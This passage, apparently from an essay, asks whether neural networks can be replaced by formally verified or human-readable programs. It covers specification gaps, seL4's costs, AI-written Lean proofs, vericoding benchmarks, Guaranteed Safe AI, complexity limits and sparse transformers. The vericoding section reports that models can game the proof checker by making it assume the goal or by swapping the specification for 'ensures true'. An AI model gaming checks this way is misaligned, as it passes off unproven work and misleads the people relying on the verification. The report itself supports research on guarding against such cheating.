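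Without the last `ensures` line, the specification only requires a result at least as large as every number in the list. A program that adds up the absolute values of the numbers satisfies this. The verifier would accept it with a flawless proof, even though it returns 15 for the list 3, 7, 5 instead of the largest number, 7. A contradictory `requires` line, such as one requiring the list to be both empty and non-empty, is even worse. It permits no inputs, so every program satisfies the specification.

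Such gaps are harder to see in longer specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) includes a task to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, with the least significant digit first. The specification requires the answer to contain only 0s and 1s and to equal the sum, but it doesn't limit the answer's length, so a program that adds a thousand useless zeros to the end of every answer would pass. The extra zeros may be harmless in a calculator, but they could exhaust the memory of a small device.

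### Proof-carrying code

Computers often run programs from authors they have no reason to trust. In his 1998 thesis, the computer scientist George Necula proposed a way to do this safely, called proof-carrying code:

1. The computer's owner publishes a policy, for example that a program may only touch its own part of the memory.
2. The author sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
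3. Software on the owner's computer reads the program and works out the logical statement that must be true if this particular program obeys the policy.
4. A checker confirms that the proof establishes that statement, and the computer runs the program.

The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program or watch it while it runs. If someone alters the program before it arrives, the statement in step 3 changes too, and the old proof will usually fail. If the proof still works, the altered program also obeys the policy.

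Necula's method originally enforced modest policies, such as type safety, which prevents a program from treating data of one kind as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use it for much more demanding policies. In 2023 they considered writing the code and the proof to be the hard steps, and AI has since improved most at those steps.

### What a verified kernel cost

The standard example of verification at scale is seL4, a kernel, which is the central part of an operating system and has full control of the machine. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The team verified 7,500 of the lines of C with 200,000 lines of handwritten proof, about 27 for every line of code. The project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. The proof assumes that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware work correctly.

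According to Heiser (2009), one of the project's leaders, writing the first C version took two weeks and testing it took two months. The kernel proof took 12 person-years, and building the mathematical tools took another 10. He estimated that repeating the verification would take about 6 person-years, and that conventional engineering of a similar kernel takes 4 to 6.

Testing found 16 bugs, and verification found another 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification, which describes what the kernel should do. So about a third of the errors that verification found were in the specification, even though specialists had written it.

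The saving compared with other secure kernels is less certain. Heiser's slides compare the project's cost of $6 million with $87 million for conventional high-security certification. But *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a post on Heiser's own blog (microkerneldude, 2016), cites an industry estimate of about $1,000 per line for a high-assurance kernel. That comes to $8.7 million for a kernel of seL4's size, a tenth of the slides' figure. The post also puts seL4's cost at two to three times that of ordinary software with weak guarantees, mainly because people write the proofs by hand.

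The proof and its tools took 22 of the 25 person-years, so if AI did all of that work, about three person-years would remain. People would still have to decide what the kernel should do, however, and the original team did much of that thinking while struggling with the proof.

### Formal mathematics in 2026

AI has advanced fastest at proving mathematical theorems, where thousands of examples exist and the checker gives immediate results. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best score on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal language, rose from about 50 per cent in mid-2024 to 99.6 per cent in August 2025. Seed-Prover, which reached that score, also proved 78.1 per cent of past olympiad problems that people had translated into formal language.

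Research mathematics followed within a year. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems as ordinary written arguments, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that they were hard to verify without expert review. In August, the company announced solutions to ten open problems, along with Lean proofs. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of an existing model, according to a company statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model that found the solutions then wrote the Lean proofs, which that figure doesn't seem to cover. OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the formal proofs, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

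On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed to an unreleased AI model. If the results are correct, the model solved about one problem in eleven. Nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

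OpenAI withdrew three of the preprints a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers relied on. OpenAI revised another fourteen, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A Lean checker would reject a proof that depended on a sign error, but only about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most of the work to be correct or fixable. He worries about the larger part that has no formal proof, where somebody has to read every line.

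Without a proof checker, people have to verify an AI's proof themselves. On 26 October, OpenAI said it had a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the 1,147-page proof is still unpublished while five physicists try to convince themselves that it is correct.

A checker can also accept a proof that hardly anyone can follow. When the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI to prove a result about fluid equations, Buckmaster called the generated proof "the most horrendous" he had seen. They still verified it in Lean a week later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing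 (so far)* (2026) believed that OpenAI's 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was technically correct, but they had learned very little from it. Proofs like these are often acceptable for software, because the user of a verified firewall wants it to work and has no need to learn from its proof.

### Proving something other than what people read

The Navier–Stokes proof also came with Lean code, but the two don't match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared several passages line by line. One inequality in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean result is weaker, and its argument is somewhat different. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong.

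The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the successful check as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

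They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The result covers all possible texts, so people can still compare a particular statement with its translation. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof tool intended to help them by showing which step of a formal proof corresponds to which step of a detailed written one.

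In verified software, misunderstanding an intermediate step of the proof does no harm. If the final theorem is that `Largest` returns the largest number, the function works no matter how strange the steps in between are. The danger is that the final theorem may differ from what people believe it to be. The checker verifies the code against the specification, but users rely on the manual, and nobody has proved that the two match.

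### From theorems to programs

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" for the task of writing code and a proof from a formal specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. A language model receives a specification and tries to write the program and its proof. Software checks the result and returns any error messages, and the model usually gets five attempts. The main results are:

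| Language | How proving works | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | An automatic solver fills in most of the steps | 68% | 82% |
| Verus, for the Rust language | Also automatic, but the proof must deal with machine details such as numbers that grow too large to store | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | The author supplies the steps | 18% | 27% |

The higher figures count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. This is fair when a checker can pick out the successes, but it overstates what each model can do alone. The models also date from 2025, and progress has been fast. On an older set of Dafny tasks, in which the model adds missing proof hints to existing code, the best score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent for one model a little over a year later.

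The models wrote plausible code easily but struggled with the proofs, especially with invariants like those in `Largest`. They also did worse on longer programs, though most tasks need fewer than 100 lines. Arithmetic on very large numbers was among the hardest subjects. Even with ten attempts per task, the nine models together solved only 48 per cent of these tasks in Dafny and 5 per cent in Verus.

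The researchers also had to prevent cheating. A model can insert a command that makes the checker assume what the model was supposed to prove, or replace the specification with `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. The researchers rejected such commands and locked the specification. The checker argument therefore holds only if the model cannot change what has to be proved.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of the successes by hand. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that AI had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but the specification did not express what was intended.

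A success rate below 100 per cent is less of a problem with proofs than with ordinary code, because every failure is visible. If a program has 100 functions and AI verifies 82, people know which 18 are left. But in a large program, the hardest properties to prove involve many functions at once. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses a theorem from seL4 to show why language models struggle with real systems. The theorem is about exchanging two capabilities, which are tokens that grant access to parts of the system. Human experts proved it with a series of commands to the proof tool. In the paper's method, a specially trained language model suggests each next step, and ordinary software repairs errors in the suggestion.

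*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) likewise treats proving code within an existing project as a separate kind of test from proving single functions. Other groups work on whole software systems. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes AutoRocq, in which AI agents write Rocq proofs for such systems, and OSS-Verify, which applies the idea to open-source libraries. These projects add proofs to mostly conventional software, and none of them verifies a substitute for a chatbot.

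### Four arrangements that share the word "verified"

Claims about verified AI are easy to misread, because the proof may be about very different things:

| Arrangement | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verified software, such as seL4 | The behaviour of conventional code | What any neural network running on it does |
| Verified shell around a network | No action that breaks the rules gets through | Whether the permitted actions are any good |
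| Proved property of a network | One fact about fixed weights, over a defined range of inputs | Everything else the network does |
| Verified replacement | The program that now does the network's job | Whatever the specification omits |

Only a verified replacement ends the lock-in for a job, because the network stays in use under the other three arrangements.

Proving a property of the network itself would make replacing it less urgent, but such proofs are difficult. The three-unit network from the beginning, which computes the larger of a and b as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), shows why. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A common method replaces every number with a range and works through the network. The first two units' outputs each lie between 0 and 1, and the third's is 0, so the method can only bound the total between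 0 and 2.

The true maximum is 1, but the method overestimates it because it ignores that the first unit's output shrinks as b grows. Cutting the range of b into n slices and treating each separately lowers the proven maximum to 1 + 1/n, so 100 slices give 1.01. But cutting every input into 100 slices in a network with 1,000 inputs would produce 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. In a deep network, the overestimates also grow from one layer to the next.

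In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten such proofs by using an understanding of how the network works. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, and proved lower limits on their accuracy. One valid proof is to run the network on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes about 16.8 million runs, and each extra number in the list multiplies the total by 64. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network attends most to the larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

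"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds on its performance. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A short proof has to assume that many small, patternless errors all push in the worst direction, which can make the guarantee very weak.

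These networks do almost the same job as `Largest`, which is correct on every list of any length and has a proof that a computer can check almost instantly. Once researchers understand a network well enough to prove a tight guarantee about it, they are probably close to being able to write a program to replace it. They are far from understanding large language models that well, so compact proofs don't yet offer a way to keep these models and have guarantees about them.

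### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combined these ideas into a general framework for producing quantitative guarantees of safety. The framework has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. Each part can be weaker or stronger. For example, a verifier might only run tests or might produce a full formal proof.

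Consider a car that brakes automatically. The specification is that it must not hit a stationary obstacle. The world model says that the brakes respond within t seconds and then slow the car by at least d metres per second every second. A car travelling at speed v therefore needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2d)

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 and d = 8, this is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. A verifier can prove that a controller which starts to brake at 35 metres or more will never hit the obstacle.

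On a wet road, d may be 4, and the car needs 60 metres to stop. It then hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, or 50 km/h. The proof is still valid because it assumes a dry road. A longer specification wouldn't help here, since the mistake is in the world model.

The framework also doesn't remove the need for a neural network. In a real car, a network would probably detect the obstacle, and nobody can state mathematically what every pedestrian looks like. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by specifying how the whole car must behave, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object. They then have to work out how accurate the detector must be for the car to meet that specification, and they still need testing to establish that it is accurate enough.

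### When nobody can write the specification

The main objection to replacing networks with verified programs is that the most valuable networks do jobs that people can't specify. Engineers often chose deep learning because they couldn't write rules for recognising a face or answering a question well. If they can't write rules for a job, they often can't write a complete specification of it either.

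Safety requirements have the same difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that DNA synthesis machines should refuse any order without a proof that the product is safe. The obvious specification is that the product won't harm people. Proving this would require an accurate mathematical model of the human body and how diseases spread, which nobody has. So the objection is partly about knowing what people want and partly about predicting what will happen, and a better theorem prover wouldn't help with either.

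Supporters of verification can reply that a much narrower specification may still be useful. The DNA machine could refuse any order that contains a stretch of genetic code from a list of known pathogens, which ordinary software can check and prove. This guarantee is smaller, because a new pathogen would get through, but it would still stop someone from ordering a copy of a known virus. A developer can also prove that a game-playing program never makes an illegal move, and use matches to find out whether it plays well. For many replacements, the most realistic approach seems to be to prove that the failures people can define won't happen, and to test the quality of everything else.

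Using probabilities can reduce the need for a perfect world model. The braking proof could cover a range of road conditions and show that the car stops in at least 99.9 per cent of emergencies. This claim is more realistic, but it still allows up to 1,000 collisions in a million emergencies. The probability also depends on the model used to calculate it. If p is the proven chance of harm and q is the chance that the model is wrong in some important way, the overall risk can be as high as p + q. Lowering p from one in a thousand to one in a billion makes little difference if q is one in a hundred, and estimates of q come from judgement and experience.

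**AI can draft the specifications too, and people can review them.** This would make human attention go much further, because a reviewer of `Largest` only has to read the three lines that describe the result. But a drafting error can make a specification too strong or too weak, and trying to prove it mainly exposes the ones that are too strong. If a specification requires something false, the proof fails and people investigate, which is how the seL4 team found many of its mistakes. A specification that requires too little is easier to prove, so nobody notices the error. Weak specifications will therefore be overrepresented among those that have been proved.

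*Pre-QED* describes a related problem with specifications that software derives from existing tests. OSS-Verify starts from fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed a library random inputs. A harness calls the library's functions in one order, so the proof covers only that order. If the harness opens a file, reads it and closes it, the proof may not cover a program that closes the file twice. *Pre-QED* instead tries to describe every legal way to use the library.

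Reviewers can look for weaknesses in a specification by giving the verifier programs they know are wrong. If it accepts the program that adds up absolute values, the specification for `Largest` needs another line. This is one of the more promising uses of an untrusted model, since AI could produce thousands of wrong programs and each one the verifier accepts reveals a gap in the specification. The method works only when somebody can tell that a program is wrong. That is easy for sorting or file handling, but two careful reviewers might disagree about whether a chatbot's advice on a difficult medical decision was a mistake.

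## How much of a large model's ability fits in a readable program

A readable program could replace a network by doing its job equally well, even if nobody can fully specify that job. Three lines are enough to replace a small network that finds the most common letter in a string. For a large language model, Segerie and Gédéon guess that the program would need 100 million lines, while sceptics expect an accurate account to be about as large as the model, and so of little use to a human reader. Nobody has written a program of either size for such a model. The evidence comes from mathematics, small experiments, and a chess program whose developers used a readable method for years and then dropped it.

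### The shortest possible description

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that generates it. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but one short line of code can produce it, as *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) shows. A string of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language matters little for large objects, because a program written in one language can run in another once a fixed-length interpreter is added.

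The same measure applies to functions, including the one a neural network computes. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses it to study how good a simple explanation can be. There are at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs of k bits or fewer, so they can describe at most that many functions. A function that takes 20 binary inputs and answers yes or no has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible input combinations, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ such functions. Programs of up to a million bits can describe only about one in 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵ of them. For nearly all the rest, the shortest description is hardly shorter than a table of the answers. Useful functions are not picked at random, though, and there is disagreement about how short their descriptions can be.

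Most people would accept a slightly wrong explanation if it were much shorter. Rao captures this with a function:

ε(k) = the smallest error of any program of at most k bits

As the program length k rises, the error ε(k) can only fall or stay level. Rao proves that a program shorter than the function's Kolmogorov complexity must give a wrong output somewhere. For example, a one-line program that forms the English past tense by adding "-ed" gets most verbs right but fails on "go", "be" and "have". English has roughly 200 irregular verbs, so a complete list of exceptions would take about 2 kilobytes. The first dozen exceptions remove most of the mistakes in ordinary text, because the most common verbs are irregular, and the last hundred remove very few. A program without those last hundred has a small average error, but its worst-case error is no lower than the one-line program's.

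Rao's theorem compares an explanation with the network's shortest description, which may be much smaller than its file of weights. A one-terabyte network could in principle have a ten-gigabyte description, a hundredth of its size. No general procedure can compute the shortest description, so we can't determine the gap for a given model by mathematics alone.

### Short, organised and predictable

A language model's training code, training text and random starting numbers together determine its weights, at least if the computers carry out every step in the same order. They are therefore a fairly short description of the model. For someone who already has the text, the rest might be a few thousand lines. But the only way to use this description to predict what the model will do is to run the training and then run the model.

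A short program isn't always a readable one. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which Suzuki and Wang acknowledge as a limit of their approach. A smaller example is the rule "halve an even number, and triple an odd number and add one". Starting from 27, the sequence takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way. Each step is easy to follow, but nobody could guess the sequence's length or peak from reading the rule.

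The training code also shows the difference between a learning method and what it learns. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to build in only the methods that can discover them. Gradient descent fits on one line, but a simple method can produce something complex. A readable learning algorithm could therefore produce a system as opaque as today's networks.

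A long description can also be usable. A dictionary has hundreds of thousands of entries, but a reader can look up one word without knowing the others. A list of a network's weights is also long, but it has no such organisation. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that an algorithm should be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that carry it out, so a complete list of a network's matrices shouldn't count as one. The readable replacement that Segerie and Gédéon have in mind would be more like the dictionary, far too long to read from beginning to end but made of parts that each make sense by themselves.

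### The argument that an accurate account must be huge

Hendrycks and Hiscott make the pessimistic case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could distil its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, they point out, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. Together with Sutton's view, the argument has five premises:

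1. The world is full of irregular detail.
2. A capable model's skill consists mainly of stored detail of this kind.
3. A description that leaves out the detail loses the skill.
4. So an accurate description of the model is about as large as the model.
5. People can't understand a description of that size.

There is plenty of evidence for irregularity. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago. The Cyc project, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984, tried to write common sense down as logical rules, such as that people love their children. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* notes that this rule has exceptions, because some people don't love their children. Cyc now holds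 more than 25 million such statements.

The second premise relies on history. Sutton's examples of computing power beating human insight come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. They show that people are bad at writing down in advance the knowledge these tasks require. They don't settle whether an AI could write it down after a network has learned it, when the AI could copy the network's answers. Polanyi's paradox, "we know more than we can tell", doesn't settle this either. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a driver who can't explain why she chose one parking space over the next, but researchers can inspect every weight in a network, while a driver can't inspect her own neurons.

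The argument is strongest on lost detail. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule works, and that risks often arise in those cases. A short explanation of the past-tense program would cover "-ed" and omit the exceptions. In a program that controls a car, the exceptions might be a pedestrian pushing a bicycle or a child in a costume.

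The step to "about as large as the model" is much weaker, because it assumes that the weights contain little redundancy. The final premise also needs a qualification, since people can use a well-organised description even if they couldn't read all of it.

### The same argument as a theorem

Suzuki and Wang turn part of this reasoning into a proof. They show that four things can't all be true at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality for a question x and an answer y is

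−log₂ Q(y|x) + length of explanation ≥ C(y|x)

where Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives to the answer and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question. The proof idea is simple. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities, and a standard code can then write the answer in about −log₂ Q bits, so that likely answers get short codes. The explanation and the code together are a program for the answer, and no program for the answer can be shorter than the shortest one.

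If the shortest program for some answer has 1,000 bits and the AI gives that answer a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, the explanation needs at least 700 bits, which is less than 100 bytes. For any single answer, the bound can hardly exceed the length of the answer, so it comes nowhere near a terabyte. It becomes large only across very many questions. Suppose there are a billion unrelated questions, each with a 20-bit answer that can't be guessed from the question. A complete explanation of an AI that knows nearly all the answers must have at least 20 billion bits, or 2.5 gigabytes. Because the facts are unrelated, no reorganisation can make the explanation smaller than this.

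Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use. That is sensible advice for explaining a network, but it doesn't help replace one. A replacement program is a complete and exact explanation of its own behaviour, so it has to be long if it performs well in a complex environment.

The theorem does not show that any real environment is complex in the required sense. Suzuki and Wang accept that a short program capturing the true relation between questions and answers would remove the difficulty. They consider such a program unlikely because nothing before large language models generated text well enough. This is reasonable evidence, but it is the same kind of historical evidence Sutton relies on.

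### Redundancy, separate parts and skills that people can teach

There are three reasons to expect a description of a large model's abilities to be smaller than its weights. Networks are redundant, some of their skills may split into separate parts, and human experts pass on much of what they know in words.

The best-established point is that the weights are redundant. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* notes that networks can often be highly compressed. Urdshals (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connects this to the fact that many different settings of the weights work about equally well. If a weight can lie anywhere in a range without affecting the result, a description only has to specify the range. Suppose weights run from −1 to 1 and one of them can vary by 0.2 in total without harm. Recording which of ten intervals it falls into is then enough, and takes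 between three and four bits instead of the 16 that developers often use. Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a reason to study models at a higher level, but it also suggests that the weights contain a lot of repetition.

Compression of this sort typically makes a network several times smaller but no easier to read. A readable program would have to be much smaller and better organised. The decompiled networks show that this is possible, but each had learned only one simple task.

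Some skills can be split between a neural network and ordinary code. Scientific American reports on work by Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, in which a neural network recognises objects in a picture and ordinary code answers questions about their positions, such as whether the ball is behind the cube. She says that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many, and reaches 92 per cent with a hundredth as many. So the pure network was using most of its examples to learn what a few lines of code could express. A network still handled the perception, however, and Hinton's remark is about perception.

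The evidence from human teaching is easy to overrate. Segerie and Gédéon cite research that extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman neural chess program, and taught them to grandmasters. This shows that some of a network's knowledge can be put in a form that people understand, but grandmasters already have decades of experience. Similarly, a recipe can include the instruction "stir until smooth" because cooks know what smooth batter looks like, while a computer would need that knowledge spelled out. Kolmogorov complexity allows for an interpreter of fixed length, but in human teaching the interpreter is a human brain, which is very large.

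### Transformers in which almost every weight is zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make networks easier to read by forcing most of their weights to be zero during training. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to everything in the next layer, and a single calculation can spread across all of those connections. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

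They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks that each required choosing between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models that predicted text equally well.

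The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections and is about as readable as a program. One unit detects that a quotation mark is present and another detects which kind it is. Later, an attention head attends to the quotation mark and copies its kind to the current position, so the model produces the matching mark.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it averages the opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens average 0.1, so the model correctly closes the list with two. In 40 tokens they average 0.05, and the model wrongly uses only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and it occurred in the full model, which is much stronger evidence for their explanation than plausibility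 alone. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as dense models of the same ability. If a dense model costs $100 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes a model easier to read but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues couldn't scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think this kind of network is unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists the loss of capability and the difficulty of scaling as problems. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests interpretability tools on a small sparse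 model and reports that the model's limited capacity restricts how abstract the recoverable concepts can be.

Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Their circuits became harder to follow as the tasks grew. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

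In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later measured how much of a sparse model has a short description. They set one weight to zero at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. From those places, they had a language model write short Python functions to predict where the weight matters, such as near words like "called" and "shouted". To score a function, they restored the weight only in the places it picked out, then only everywhere else. If the first restoration undid 80 per cent of the damage and the second undid 10 per cent, the score would be 0.8, the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1. A function succeeded if it scored at least 0.75 and picked out no more than half of the text.

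| Model | Weights | Nonzero weights with a description that held up on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code model | Sparse | 15% |
| Story model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small general model | Dense | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helped. But in the best case the method found reliable descriptions for only 15 per cent of the weights that have any effect, and those descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Better language models may raise that figure by writing better descriptions, but it is still low for a tiny model that researchers designed to be readable.

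### Decision trees and formulas

Distillation means training a simpler model to imitate a larger one. If the simpler model is a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, people can follow every decision it makes. Suzuki and Wang describe such models as giving up some performance for the sake of explanation.

The form of the simpler model can matter more than its size. Suppose a network reports whether a string of 20 bits contains an odd number of 1s. A program only has to count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. A decision tree has to check every bit, because any of them can change the answer, so it ends in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 branches. Both are exact, and anyone can trace how either reaches a given answer, but only the program makes the rule clear. Suzuki and Wang note that decision trees and similar lists don't necessarily benefit from subroutines,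 the reusable pieces that keep ordinary programs short.

Rao proves a related result for smooth functions, whose output can't jump when an input changes slightly. In the worst case, the length of an accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If we split each input into ten ranges and store one value for every combination, two inputs need 100 values and ten inputs need 10 billion. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels would need 10⁷⁸⁴. Real tasks can't be this bad, because networks with a few thousand weights recognise handwritten digits in such pictures quite well. Such a network is a far shorter description of the task, but its existence doesn't prove that a readable one exists.

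Formulas work well when the thing to be learned follows a short law, such as the one for a falling object or the Discrete Transformer's rule for comparing two bits. Few people expect a short formula for recognising a face or choosing a tactful reply.

### Stockfish

The chess engine Stockfish is the best long-running comparison between a readable program and a learned one. It looks ahead through possible moves and gives a value to each position it reaches. Until 2020 it calculated that value with a formula that experts had built from chess concepts. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the neural network that the developers then added, which starts from basic inputs such as where the pieces are. The developers trained it on millions of positions, whose values they had obtained by searching a moderate number of moves ahead.

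The network roughly halved the speed of the search, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, but the engine still became at least 80 Elo points stronger. (Elo is the standard chess rating, in which a difference between two players predicts their results.) The notes for Stockfish 14 put the engine's average progress from 2016 to 2021 at about 80 points a year, so the first network was worth about a year of work. By August 2023, when the developers deleted the readable formula, it was about 250 points behind, according to a copy of the project's wiki on Lichess. For a rating difference D, the weaker side's expected share of the points is

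1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

which for D = 250 is about 19 per cent. The notes for Stockfish 16.1, the release that dropped the formula, report a further gain of up to 27 points.

The readable version of Stockfish was good enough to beat people at chess, but not to beat other engines. Conversation and vision are harder to handle with readable code because they have no exact rules and no clear winner.

Stockfish still uses a readable search program, but a neural network now evaluates the positions. Someone who wants to know why the engine made a bad move can find the position it valued wrongly, but not why it got that value. In the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one participant complained that the old formula had about a dozen factors that matched human ideas and that users could switch on and off, which the network lacks.

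However, people wrote Stockfish's old formula, and a modern AI might write a better one by copying the network's judgements. Stockfish is therefore a convincing test of human programmers against learning, but much weaker evidence about AI programmers.

### A flower recogniser built from parts

Segerie and Gédéon tried to replace one opaque network with readable structure in a prototype that decides whether a picture shows a particular kind of flower. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped build a map of visual features, in which petals and a central disk make up a flower head. Small networks then detect the features. The detector for flower heads was right about 85 per cent of the time.

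On a set with equal numbers of flower and non-flower pictures, where guessing would score 50 per cent, the prototype was 76 per cent accurate and an ordinary small network was 92 per cent accurate. The prototype therefore made three times as many mistakes. Part of the loss may come from chaining steps together. If a decision needs five steps and each is right 95 per cent of the time, all five are right only about 77 per cent of the time. An ordinary network can avoid some of this loss because training adjusts all its layers together.

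The post's figures are inconsistent. It gives 76 per cent with fewer than 1,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) in each network, but a reader's comment quotes an earlier version with 79 per cent and fewer than 1,000 neurons, and the post's description of its method also refers to neurons. A network with 1,000 neurons usually has many thousands of parameters, so it isn't clear that the two systems were comparable in size. The result comes from a rough first try by a small team in 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

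The map's growth may be a more serious problem. Segerie and Gédéon report that the map grew in proportion to the number of pictures Claude processed. A description that grows with every example is becoming a list of the examples, and ImageNet, the source of the pictures, has more than a million. Segerie and Gédéon hope that a language model could periodically reorganise the map and keep what matters. Whether this makes the growth level off is an important test of the whole proposal. If the map kept growing at the same rate, the pessimists would be right about images.

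### A hundred million lines

Segerie and Gédéon estimate the size of a full replacement from how much a person could learn. Someone who learned one new concept every minute, day and night, for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, which they say is about the size of Apple's macOS.

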